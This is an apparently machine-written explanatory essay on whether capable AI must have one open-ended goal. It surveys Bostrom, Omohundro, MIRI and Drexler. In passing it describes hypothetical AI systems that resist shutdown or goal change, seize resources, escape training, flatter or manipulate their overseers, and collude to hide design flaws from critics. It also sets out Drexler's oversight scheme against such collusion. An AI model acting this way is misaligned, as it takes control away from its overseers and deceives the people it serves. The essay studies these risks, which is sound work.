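# Must advanced AI pursue one unbounded objective, or can it be given bounded goals and restrictions?

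## What it means for an objective to be final, single or bounded

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or outdoes people across a wide variety of cognitive tasks (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018, *AGI Safety Literature Review*). Much of the argument that such a system would be dangerous concerns its objective. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagined an AI whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. In the usual telling, this "paperclip maximiser" turns the whole Earth into paperclips, people included. The danger comes from its objective, not from malice. That objective is single, final (the AI wants paperclips for their own sake) and unbounded (no number of paperclips is enough).

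Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a capable, general AI must have one unbounded objective. The terms they use come mostly from ethics and economics.

### Goals, utilities and maximisers

A final goal, also called an ultimate or terminal goal, is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps with another goal. If someone saves money to buy a boat so that she can sail, saving the money and buying the boat are instrumental goals. Sailing is her final goal if she can give no further reason for it. People differ in their final goals. A hedonist's may be happiness, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out, while a deontologist's may be to act in accordance with a moral law.

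In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defines an agent, very roughly, as a system that has goals in the external world, has beliefs about that world, and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. The definition does not require consciousness or feeling.

Decision theory represents an agent's goals with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Since an action may lead to any of several outcomes, the theory ranks actions by expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with an umbrella to carry has a utility of 5, getting wet has 0, and staying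 dry with free hands has 10.

- Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather, so its expected utility is 5.
- Leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.

A maximiser is an agent that picks the action with the highest expected utility, so a maximiser with these numbers takes the umbrella. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of the outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the maximiser leaves it at home. The maximiser's choice therefore depends on the size of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order.

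An agent with one utility function may have many final goals. The walker cares about being dry and about having her hands free, and her utility function only records how she trades them off. It is not another goal, called "utility", that she is after. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, uses a utility function in the same way for a robot that is meant to play both chess and checkers and has to decide which to play next.

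There is also a dispute about what a utility function is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility theory, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), describes one camp that takes it to measure something real, such as strength of desire, and another that takes it to be a convenient way of representing preferences. On the second view, calling an AI a maximiser describes a pattern in its choices. The description can be true even if nobody wrote a utility function into the machine or could find one there.

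### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

One of the two theses behind most of the debate is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. It holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, not wisdom. On this view, a superintelligent machine could have the sole aim of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or of calculating decimals of pi. Bostrom allows exceptions in extreme cases. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also notes that the thesis is about what is logically possible, so giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might still be very hard.

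Some critics of Bostrom's thesis dispute what "intelligence" means. According to Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon accept the thesis for means-ends reasoning but hold that an AI could threaten humanity only with a richer general intelligence, one that includes reflecting on its own goals and changing them. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any such self-examination. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further than Müller and Cannon and calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic, arguing that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve survival and are value-laden from the start. That is a fair point about organisms, and it may bear on which AI systems people are likely to produce. But Bostrom claimed only that a clever machine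 with a trivial goal is possible, and the argument does not show otherwise.

The orthogonality thesis, which is often cited as a reason for alarm about advanced AI, is neutral on whether an AI's final goal is bounded. If almost any final goal can be combined with high intelligence, then so can a small one that an agent can finish in a few hours.

The instrumental convergence thesis concerns means. A few instrumental goals, such as survival and resources, serve almost any final goal, and so an observer might predict that an intelligent agent will pursue them without knowing what it is ultimately after. The idea goes back to Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, who wrote of "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present in a sufficiently advanced system of any design unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His list runs as follows:

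- to model its own operation and improve itself;
- to clarify its goals and represent them as a utility function;
- to approximate rational economic behaviour;
- to protect the utility function from modification, and its measurements of utility from corruption;
- to protect itself from harm;
- to acquire resources and use them efficiently.

The reasoning behind each item is short. For example, a robot whose goal is to play good chess has a reason to prevent people from turning it off, because it can't play chess once it is off. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, remarked that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood this, while very smart people continued to dispute it.

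Bostrom listed five instrumental goals: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals as they are), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. He disliked calling them "drives" because the word suggests a psychological urge. He observed that most people file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

His version comes with important conditions. The argument for self-preservation assumes a final goal that extends some way into the future. He expects an agent to value cognitive enhancement very highly in the special case where its goals are "fairly unbounded" and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence. An agent that lacks the technology to gather resources easily may find that getting more isn't worth the effort. Some goals require almost no resources, such as the goal of doing nothing, an example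 from Bales and colleagues.

The thesis also includes a step from what would be useful to what agents will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the two. He writes that money would help with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The example requires an agent with more than one final goal. For someone who cared only about money, the risk of failure would be the only reason not to rob the bank. Formal models and experiments are needed to establish how far the prediction holds for actual agents, but the number and shape of an agent's goals already affect what the thesis predicts.

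### Three claims that travel together

The paperclip maximiser has an ultimate goal, has only one, and can never complete it. These properties are separate, though seeing them together in one vivid example makes them easy to conflate. An argument that a general AI would have one of them may not show that it would have the others.

Researchers disagree about whether a general AI must have an ultimate goal at all. Both of Bostrom's theses assume that AI systems will have goals of some kind, and Bales and colleagues think this assumption deserves more scrutiny. They cite Joe Carlsmith in its favour, who argues that systems with goals are so useful for complex work that designers will build them on purpose, or training will produce them by accident. They also cite Eric Drexler, who holds that advanced AI without goals in the relevant sense is both possible and desirable. Tarsney leaves open whether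 enough cognitive ability must bring agency with it, though he thinks people will probably choose to build agents anyway. His prediction is about engineers and markets, so it doesn't show that intelligence requires agency.

The claim that there must be only one ultimate goal is much older. Aristotle held that every person has, or should have, a single end. *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics* (Hardie, 1965) quotes the passage where he argues that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on to infinity and our desire would be empty and vain. This shows at most that every chain of reasons stops somewhere, not that they all stop in the same place. One of a person's chains may end in friendship and another in knowing how the stars formed.

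*Subjective functions* (2025) also questions whether all intelligence falls under a single "ultimate" objective such as reproductive fitness. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals*, treats an AI system as a layered artefact, in which hardware supports a trained model, the model supports a service, and the service operates within an institution. People may impose different ends at different layers, and those ends can conflict. But these are purposes that people bring to the system, which might still have a single objective of its own. "Single" is also ambiguous. An agent that weighs ten final goals in one utility function has one ranking of outcomes but cares about ten things. Proving that it must have one ranking would not show that it must have only one final goal.

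The remaining claim is that the goal must be open-ended. An objective is open-ended if the agent can always do better at it with more resources, time or effort. A single goal need not be like that. For example, a courier whose only final goal was to deliver one letter by noon would have nothing left to pursue after noon. Having several goals doesn't supply a limit either. An agent that valued both mathematical knowledge and beautiful buildings, and could never have enough of either, would have as much use for another planet as the paperclip maximiser would. Thorstad's scruples about banks restrain him because of what he values, and valuing a greater number of other things might not have restrained him.

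### Ways to bound an objective

Someone who wants to limit what an AI system pursues can limit several quantities, and the system may respect a limit on one while taking the others to extremes. The table uses the example of a robot whose job is to paint a garden fence.

| What the bound concerns | For the fence-painting robot | What this bound alone leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The amount wanted | One coat on this fence | Endless inspection and repainting to be sure the coat is there |
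| The region and period | Only this garden, only until Friday | Drawing on any quantity of outside resources before Friday |
| The effort spent | At most two hours and five litres of paint | Great damage from a small effort, such as paint in the well |
| The side effects allowed | Flower beds and the neighbour's wall stay as they were | Weeks of painstaking work, so long as nothing else changes |
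| The means permitted | No borrowing the neighbour's ladder without asking | Unlimited use of every means that the rule permits |

Limiting where the valued outcome lies does not limit where the agent acts. Bostrom gives a larger-scale example than the fence. A superintelligence that cared only about what happens on its home planet would still have instrumental reasons to harvest resources from the rest of the cosmos, since it could use them to compute better arrangements for the planet and to build ever stronger defences around it.

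A bounded task is a goal that an agent can fully meet within a limited space and time, with limited effort. This is close to the meaning of "task" in *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. The entry treats excess effort and excess impact as separate problems. Arbital's *Limited AGI* distinguishes bounds on what a system tries to do from limits on what it can do, such as limits on its ability to model human minds. A limit on ability might make a system safer while leaving its objective just as open-ended.

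A restriction is a rule about which means an agent may use, whatever its goal, so it can apply even to an agent with an unbounded objective. For example, a chess player who refuses to cheat may still want to win every game ever played.

### Why bounded utility is not a bounded task

"Bounded" has a different, established meaning in decision theory, where a utility function is bounded if its values have upper and lower limits. Theorists care about this because of puzzles such as the St. Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays the player 2ⁿ if that happens on toss n. The expected payment is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 and so on, or 1 + 1 + 1 without end. If the payments are in units of utility, the game has infinite expected utility, and a maximiser would give up any finite good to play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists an upper limit on utility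 among the proposed solutions.

It is easy to put an upper bound on utility. Tarsney notes that when the set of possible outcomes is finite, utilities are bounded automatically and can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1. But such a bound does very little to limit what an agent does. Suppose the utility of n paperclips is n/(n + 1). Nine paperclips are then worth 0.9, ninety-nine are worth 0.99, and no number of paperclips reaches 1. The function is bounded, but the objective is still open-ended because every extra paperclip adds some utility. The gains shrink quickly, but a maximiser with no other goal has no reason to stop while any gain remains.

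Even a utility function that reaches its maximum can concern the whole future, and whether the task is bounded depends on what the agent can still gain by acting. Suppose an agent assigns 1 to every history in which a certain monument is still standing in a million years, and 0 to every other history. A single intact monument is enough to reach the maximum, but raising the chance of success from 0.98 to 0.99 still adds 0.01 to expected utility, so the agent could spend a very long time guarding the site against erosion and against people who might want the land. A short deadline removes most of that work, but some doubt may remain. Bostrom observes that a maximiser that had already made exactly 32 paperclips could keep testing whether it had done so, if further tests used up nothing it valued.

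One view, which goes back to Omohundro, is that learning and self-improvement push almost every sufficiently powerful system towards the same architecture, a rational maximiser that protects a single utility function and can always use more resources. Everitt and colleagues report Drexler's alternative view that general intelligence needs no ultimate goal, because an increasingly automated process of AI development could become superhumanly capable without containing any agent that plans to achieve one. *Task AGI*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, presents an intermediate view, that a system can be goal-directed but bounded by design, carrying out a series of human orders of limited scope, although the entry rates the problem of building one safely as "insanely difficult".

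## The case that capable AI ends up with one open-ended objective

The best-known defenders of something like Omohundro's view now work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder, and Nate Soares, its president, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which has a large online supplement. Their colleague Rob Bensinger has argued the case in several shorter pieces, and Thane Ruthenis, who also writes on AI alignment, has defended a part of it that concerns training. In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, Bensinger (2023) acknowledges that people hold the view because many considerations seem to support it, not because of one crisp deduction. The considerations about what form an AI's objective will take start from what it takes to solve a hard problem.

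### Steering towards a target

Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, observed that the language models of the time were bad at long projects, such as large feats of engineering or a series of novels with plenty of foreshadowing, and that they didn't seem to want anything. He claimed that these were more or less the same fact. By "wanting" he meant only observable behavior. In this sense, an AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself back in, people might reasonably start to talk about its goals, whatever was going on inside it.

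Long projects require this kind of persistence because nobody can plan them fully in advance. Soares gives the example of biological research, where a complete plan would need a branch for every possible result of every experiment, and there would soon be too many to write down. Whoever does the research has to keep working out the next step while pursuing the same goal.

In *The Road to Wanting*, part of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe how such behaviour might develop by degrees. A thermostat that heats a house below 70°F and cools it above 74°F already steers a little, but it predicts nothing, and if its thermometer stuck at 67°F it would run the heater for ever. *Sphex* wasps do somewhat better. A wasp drags a cricket to her burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, and then comes out to fetch the cricket. Each time the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket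 a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp repeated the whole routine, forty times in all. In another colony of the same species, a wasp learned after two or three rounds to take the cricket straight in.

Planning is more flexible than following a fixed routine. A driver who has learned the street map can drive anywhere on it, whereas memorised directions such as "sharp left at the gas station" work for only one journey. Similarly, a model of the world, combined with a search for plans and a way of rating outcomes, can be used to pursue any goal. An AI company that trains a system to solve many kinds of hard problems is therefore likely to get machinery that could serve goals the company never had in mind.

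MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), written mostly by Bensinger, uses the chess program Stockfish as its example. Stockfish keeps trying to win whatever its opponent does, and it changes tactics as soon as the opponent blocks a plan. An AI this persistent outside chess would treat a person in its way as an obstacle, much like a wall. It would also have reasons, which Omohundro described, to resist being switched off or given a new goal.

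Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who pioneered training from human feedback, objected in the discussion under Soares's post. He argued that a system can be good at answering "Which action would maximise X?" without wanting X, because it may apply the same skill to Y if someone asks about Y next. If "wanting X" means only that the system proposes good, adaptable strategies when someone asks for X, then the user controls what it wants by changing the prompt. Arguments for danger work only if the system has wants that people can't change or test. Christiano thought the argument was persuasive mostly because it switched between these two meanings of "wanting".

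Another commenter observed that a chess program makes excellent long-term plans but does nothing if its opponent swaps the pieces around or refuses to carry out its moves. That seems right, and it weakens MIRI's example, because Stockfish persists only within the game it computes.

One reply is that engineers can put a language model inside a program that keeps prompting it for the next step, and the whole system may then persist in a way that the model alone does not. Soares also replies that the target an AI pursues may not be the one anyone asked for. Early humans, for example, behaved as though they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, but later humans invented birth control. Both replies need a further argument that the target will last beyond the task. Steering is good reason to expect a system to have goals while it works, but only weak reason to expect an ultimate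 goal, because an instruction that applies for one afternoon can also define success for a planner. It is no reason to expect only one goal, or an open-ended one. The thermostat, Yudkowsky and Soares's simplest example of steering, has a target that it can fully meet.

### Whether training supplies a fixed goal

A "wrapper-mind" is an agent whose reasoning and planning all serve one fixed goal. The blogger nostalgebraist (2022) challenged the habit of assuming that advanced AI would have this structure, in *wrapper-minds are the enemy* and elsewhere. Ruthenis (2022) tried to supply the missing argument in *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, answering that training pushes agents towards this structure.

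Ruthenis's argument concerns any process that improves an agent by small steps according to some score, R. Evolution is one such process. Another is gradient descent, which companies use to train neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their internal numbers in whichever direction improves the score. Ruthenis grants that reasoning explicitly about R is often a poor way to score well, because habits and rules of thumb are faster. He also grants that a system can do a simple task, as a calculator does sums, without single-mindedly pursuing a goal. But he argues that if an agent has to perform in a huge variety of settings, including some it has never met, any rule of thumb, or any goal that merely tends to go along with R, will fail to match R in at least one of them. The agent will then score badly, and the process will correct it. He concludes that only aiming at R itself works in every setting.

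He then argues that the agent will aim at nothing else. In some settings it will have very few resources or a low chance of success. Any effort it spends on another goal in those settings lowers its score, so training gradually removes the other goals. Training also corrects the agent whenever it passes up resources it could have used. In the limit, the agent pursues only R, as hard as it can.

If this argument worked, it would support the claims that an agent ends up with an ultimate goal and that it has only one. A critic who debated Ruthenis at length under the essay thought that it conflated the structure of an agent's motives with their target. An agent that cares about something else, but understands that it is in training, can score as well as one that cares about R. It might even know the exact formula for R and use that knowledge to avoid further correction. The critic also suspected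 that the reasoning was circular, because if an agent turns out not to pursue R, a defender can always say that the training wasn't varied enough. The necessary variety might also be unattainable. If it took a trillion episodes, a clever agent could have settled on some other goal and escaped from training long before then.

Ruthenis partly conceded. He still held that an agent facing very varied settings needs something that generates new rules of thumb on the spot, and that training would tend to point this generator roughly at R. He was "ambivalent" about its structure. It might be a fixed wrapper or emerge from many smaller motives, and he expected the truth to be more convoluted than either. He had already written in the essay that the process could stop halfway, as it did with humans, and that it wouldn't produce clean wrapper-minds.

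The argument still supports a plausible claim about the direction in which training pushes, but not about where training ends. Even the full version would not settle whether the goal was open-ended, because that depends on R. For example, if R rewards an agent for fixing one fault in one program by the end of the episode, an agent that cared only about R would have a goal with a deadline.

### Conflicting goals and the gains from a compromise

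Training could leave an AI with several conflicting goals, or with goals that change from day to day. Bensinger explains that Yudkowsky thinks goals may well start out unstable and become more stable over time, because an agent with stable goals is better at steering the future.

Bensinger argues that instability in an agent's goals tends to disappear once the agent is capable enough. The example is Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon and then wants very different things. Once human-Alice is capable enough, she will want to chain up the werewolf, cure herself or brainwash her other self. Alternatively, the two selves could make a deal. If one keeps turning a switch on and the other keeps turning it off, both use up resources and neither gets what it wants. They would do better to become a single new agent that pursues a compromise between their goals.

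If each self has 100 hours a month and spends 40 of them undoing the other's work, a truce frees 80 hours in total, and both are better off if each gets some of them. A deal is efficient if neither self could do better without the other doing worse. Decision theory shows that if the two can settle some matters by lottery, any efficient deal maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, w × (human-Alice's utility) + (1 − w) × (werewolf-Alice's utility), for some weight w from 0 to 1. The merged Alice would look to an observer like an agent with one utility function. Coherence arguments support a similar conclusion, based on the losses an agent suffers when its choices are inconsistent.

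This supports the claim that a capable AI will have a single objective only in the sense that it will have one ranking of outcomes, not in the stronger sense that it will care about only one thing. The merged Alice still cares about everything either of her selves cared about. Merging also doesn't make a goal open-ended. If the woman wanted a quiet house and the werewolf wanted one deer a month, the merged Alice would want only those two things.

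The example also makes bargaining easy by giving each self a whole human mind, which can foresee the next full moon, understand what the other wants and keep a promise. The motives inside a trained network may lack these abilities. Shard theory, an account of how learning systems acquire values, holds that training produces many fragments of motivation, or "shards", each active in certain situations. Its proponents estimated that most shards optimise only in the sense that a bacterium or a thermostat does. Richard Ngo, who quotes this estimate in *ricraz's Shortform*, finds it incomplete. He sees a gradual spectrum from rules of thumb to agents, on which simple parts can combine into something that pursues long-term goals. That may be so, but simple parts would have to combine into such agents before any bargaining could happen. A heater set to 74°F and an air conditioner set to 70°F will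 keep working against each other because neither is able to negotiate.

The owner of the house will notice the bill, and Bensinger makes a similar point about AI. Engineers have reason to remove such waste, as do systems that can modify their own thinking, and training also favors removing it. This is a better argument than the bargain because it doesn't require the parts to do anything. But engineers will remove only the conflicts that cause problems they notice, and training will remove only those that lower the score. Two motives that never conflict during training could stay unreconciled for a long time.

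### One preference that is never satisfied

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* that an AI's preferences are open-ended overall if even one of its goals is, however modest the others are. A diver who runs out of air, for example, will fight her way to the surface, but once she has enough oxygen she stops thinking about it and doesn't stockpile canisters. If she also wants to make the world better, a goal with no natural end, her preferences as a whole are open-ended.

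Suppose the AI's utility is the sum of a hundred terms, and ninety-nine of them have reached their maximum. Any action that raises the last term without lowering the others still raises the total. The AI will therefore use its spare resources, of which it might have a great many, to raise that term.

Lingering doubt can have the same effect, and so can the wish to protect something forever. Bostrom describes an agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI building defences against aliens who might arrive millions of years from now. Even a superintelligence that wanted only to paint one car red could keep checking the colour and fortify the car against anyone who might repaint it.

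On this view, messy goals increase the risk, because each added preference is another that could be open-ended. Suppose, for illustration, that each of an AI's preferences has a 5% chance of being open-ended, independently of the others. An AI with fifty preferences would then have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of having at least one that is open-ended.

This is the strongest argument for an open-ended objective, and it doesn't depend on the AI having a single final goal. But it assumes that the AI combines all its preferences into one total and consults that total in every situation. An AI might instead have an insatiable impulse to flatter people that is active only when there is somebody to flatter. That impulse would give it no reason to want another solar system. An unsatisfied preference can take over the AI's spare resources only if it is always active and can direct long-range plans.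 Assuming that it meets both conditions means assuming a good part of the conclusion.

An AI that can never be fully satisfied also won't necessarily take everything. Suppose an AI would gain 1 unit of utility by covering an inhabited valley with computers, and lose 5 units by driving out the people who live there. It would leave the valley alone, even though its desire for computers has no limit. A strong enough preference against harming people can outweigh that desire, even if the AI can fully satisfy the preference by staying away from them. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a superintelligence would have to give up a little to leave people alone, so it would need a reason to do so, and they don't expect training to give it one. They compare our position to that of chimpanzees, which are endangered even though many people care about them, because people also want land and wood. They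 may be right, but this is a prediction about what the AI will value, and it doesn't follow from the fact that some of the AI's preferences can never be fully satisfied.

In *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, the AI safety group Redwood Research points out that some unintended preferences take few resources to satisfy. If an AI wants a grader to give its work a high score, for example, its developers could simply provide the score without changing the model. Redwood recommends that developers consider satisfying such preferences as long as they haven't caught the AI behaving dangerously, because refusing makes a cooperative relationship hostile for no good reason. But Redwood doesn't expect the method to work indefinitely, and it makes an exception for AIs vastly more powerful than humanity, the kind Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

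### Pushing hard and pushing a little

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the argument about unsatisfied preferences a simplified version of a deeper one, which they give in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*. "Push the world in this direction" is a simple rule for a planner. A rule for a modest planner is longer, because it has to tell the planner to push only a little, to build nothing else that pushes harder, and not to go to extremes to get the amount of pushing exactly right. They expect the simpler structure to be more stable as an AI grows more capable, reflects on itself and changes.

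A large international project could try to train a modest AI by writing practice problems that penalise it for doing more than a task needs or for persisting when it should have given up. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that this training would have only a superficial effect, which would disappear by the time the AI was capable enough to cure cancer. A lazy AI might also build a hard-working one to save itself trouble. Bensinger adds that training an AI to be mild works against training it to be effective.

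The claim that open-ended goals are simpler than bounded ones has less support than the rest of the case. Its proponents present it as a recurring lesson from research on the problem, not as a theorem, and they give no measure of simplicity for checking it. How simple a rule is depends partly on the language it is written in, and an ordinary computer program needs only one line to stop after a fixed number of steps. The thermostat again counts against the claim, since it is about as simple as a steering device can be and pushes no further than it has to. A defender could reply that a thermostat doesn't plan, and that a clever planner told to keep a house between 70°F and 74°F might start guarding the house against power cuts. That seems a fair reply for targets in the outside world, because the planner can never be certain of meeting them. It is a weaker reply when the limit is on the planner's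 own effort.

People seem to be another counterexample, since many have modest ambitions. Yudkowsky and Soares say they have a couple of times asked such people to imagine having a reliable, friendly genie, and whether they would then at least consider wiping out malaria. The question shows that people hold back partly because acting is hard, and it would be easier for a very capable AI. But someone who would use one wish to end malaria might have no use for a thousandth wish.

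### Messy goals that nobody chose

In Yudkowsky's paperclip example, an AI acquires a goal by accident during training, and the arrangement of matter that best satisfies it happens to be a tiny molecule shaped something like a paperclip. He has called the version in which a paperclip factory's AI follows its orders too literally a silly distortion, and none of these writers expects that to happen. MIRI says that developers are nowhere near being able to cause a disaster by choosing the wrong goal, because they have no reliable way to make an AI pursue any particular goal.

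In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's motives to resemble a squirrel's. A squirrel hoards nuts because it has an urge to, not as part of a plan to survive the winter and have offspring. Evolution found that urge more easily than it could have found a squirrel that understood winter. They suspect that gradient descent works similarly, and that language models' tendency to flatter their users is one such urge. A superintelligence might inherit many such urges.

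Their case for danger also doesn't depend on a single, unchanging goal. Bensinger says a system can have goals in the sense that worries him without having only one goal, without all its parts working towards the same goal, and without its goal staying perfectly stable. He thinks the danger lies in the plans themselves, because any sequence of actions that achieves something hard enough is likely to involve gathering power and removing obstacles. Some who share his worry add that a mind whose goals kept shifting would still seek most of the usual instrumental goals, since money and influence are useful for whatever it wants next. This is reasonable, although such a mind would have less reason to protect its current goal from change.

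Bensinger also says that it is possible to build an artificial mind with more or less any properties, but he thinks this is too hard for people to do in the time they have, with anything like their present understanding. On his account, then, a capable AI need not have one open-ended objective, but developers will end up with one that does if they don't know how to build anything else.

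## The case that general intelligence needs no ultimate goal

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks developers already know how to build AI without an ultimate goal. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he observed that AI companies make systems that perform tasks for someone, such as translating a book or steering a car. He called these tasks services, and one possible service is developing new services. A collection of systems that could supply any service on request, including new ones, would have general intelligence in his sense, although no single system would need to be general or have an ultimate goal. Other writers have argued that even a single mind could do without an ultimate goal, or could revise the one it has.

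### Learning, performing and surviving

Drexler thinks the word "intelligence" conflates two abilities, learning and performing. People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because of what she can already do. If a drug stopped a brilliant engineer from forming new long-term memories, she could still solve hard problems. AI developers routinely separate the two abilities. They train a model, freeze it and release copies that work without learning anything. Self-driving cars, for example, can improve without modifying themselves. They can send their records to a central developer, who trains a new version and sends it to every car, so all of them benefit from one car's mistake.

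On this account, rewards are also used only in training. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts a system so that highly scored behaviour becomes more likely, but the finished system runs without a score. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, adds that training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play often, or at all.

Freezing a model prevents training from changing its goals while it works, but the model may still have goals. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, doesn't learn during a game, yet it plays to win. Drexler therefore needs a further argument about what goals, if any, training gives a model, and he bases it on a comparison with evolution.

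Evolution selects whole organisms, and an animal that fails to look after itself leaves no descendants, so animal intelligence developed to serve self-preservation. Developers, by contrast, select a model's parameters, design and training method by how well the model performs tasks. The model's own survival is not part of the training objective. Drexler compares this with breeding domestic animals. People bred dairy cattle for milk, and the cattle now depend on people.

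*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* similarly points out that a thirsty animal will travel far to find water, whereas an AI whose data centre lost power would stop, because keeping the power on is left to staff and hardware. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry thinks the word "goal" misleads people because it covers both an animal's permanent drives and a program's narrow, temporary targets.

Drexler grants that language models can reproduce patterns of seeking survival and power in some contexts, because they learn from text written by people who wanted both. He thinks developers can change such patterns more easily than anyone could change an animal's drives. That is plausible, but a pattern that appears only in certain contexts may be easy to miss in testing.

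The larger difficulty is that Omohundro and Bostrom never relied on an evolved will to live. Omohundro's chess robot has no survival instinct, and has reason to stay switched on only because doing so serves its goal. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a December 2025 essay in his newsletter AI Prospects, Drexler accepts that systems that persistently pursue unbounded goals would favour acquiring resources and preserving themselves, and might get round constraints. He disputes only the claim that high capability requires such goals.

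*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that instrumental convergence is ruled out because the real world contains too many interacting variables for any physical computer to evaluate a realistic utility function. But Stockfish beats the best human players without evaluating every possible chess game. Similarly, a planner with only a rough model of the world could work out that it will achieve nothing once someone has switched it off.

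### A large project without a single planner

Human organisations complete projects that no member fully understands. Drexler's example is the spacecraft that reached the Moon. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, another of his AI Prospects essays from 2025, divides such work into four roles: proposing plans, choosing among them, carrying them out and overseeing the work.

Several AI models draft rival plans and criticise each other's. A model that designs a barrier would discuss with city officials what they want and turn their wishes into technical requirements. It would then repeatedly generate a design, simulate it in a storm and score the result. It would produce only documents, which the city could throw away.

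The city council chooses the plan. One option might be a movable gate that costs two billion pounds and keeps the harbour open, and another might be a wall that costs half as much and closes it. AI advisers explain the costs and risks, but people decide how much the harbour matters. Drexler thinks strategic decisions are rarely so urgent that people would have to hand them over to a machine.

Specialised systems then each carry out part of the plan. One surveys the seabed by March, another buys steel within a fixed budget, and another schedules the cranes. Doing such a job well means using less time and money, so a system that sought extra resources would be doing it badly. Separate systems check spending, deadlines and safety rules, and report to the council. If the survey finds soft mud where the plan assumed rock, the planners revise the plan. Drexler says that sensible plans include arrangements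 for revising them, so the problem of an AI that resists correction does not arise.

He also has a specific remedy for advisers that manipulate their clients, which is to score an adviser on how well its plan would work once adopted. Suppose a barrier is worth 100 to the city if the council builds it and 0 if it doesn't. An honest report has a 50% chance of persuading the council, and an exaggerated one has a 90% chance. If developers score the adviser on the results it brings about, the honest report has an expected score of 0.5 × 100 = 50 and the exaggerated one 0.9 × 100 = 90, so training favours exaggeration. If they assume adoption when they score the plan, both reports score 100 and exaggerating gives no advantage.

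This requires a sound estimate of how well the plan would work. If the score depends on the council's impression of the plan, flattery will again raise it. Drexler himself expects competition between AI companies to favour advisers that manipulate their clients, unless something counteracts that pressure.

### Whether the parts would act as one

The flood project as a whole steers towards a target and adapts to obstacles, much as Soares describes. Drexler argues that it still need not be a single optimiser spread over many machines, because there is no standard way to add up the utilities of separate agents, and a group of rational agents can reach an outcome that they all like less than another available one. The planner and its critic are also meant to work against each other, and the council can consult one without the other. An economy also accumulates resources and improves its technology,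 Drexler says, but that doesn't imply it has a will.

That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks many agents must together form a single agent. But companies and ant colonies also consist of many parts, and it can be very hard to change what they pursue. Drexler accepts that connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and he calls for research on how to avoid this. In the flood project, the overall goal comes from the council. If the councillors began approving every recommendation without reading it, the work of proposing, carrying out and reviewing plans would continue without them, and whatever standard the system used to rank plans would in effect become the project's ultimate goal. The arrangement's safety therefore depends on people continuing to do their part, which dividing up the work doesn't ensure.

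Soares has a different objection. He expects that if developers split intelligence into services, either none of them will be capable enough to matter or one of them will pose the whole problem of making a general AI safe. In the flood project, that one would probably be a planner. Drexler answers that a planner can be brilliant at drafting plans without being disposed to carry them out. This seems right for a barrier that engineers can design on paper, but less convincing for Soares's example of biological research, where the planner has to stay involved for years.

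The parts might also collude. A planner could slip a hidden flaw into a design, for example, and its critics could keep quiet about it. Drexler lists conditions that make this harder:

- many systems are involved, and a single honest one is enough to expose the scheme;
- the systems have different training and conflicting objectives;
- they can communicate only through a few limited channels;
- each answers one question at a time, with no memory of earlier ones.

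He argues that developers have ordinary reasons to want most of these conditions anyway, since diverse critics also catch honest mistakes.

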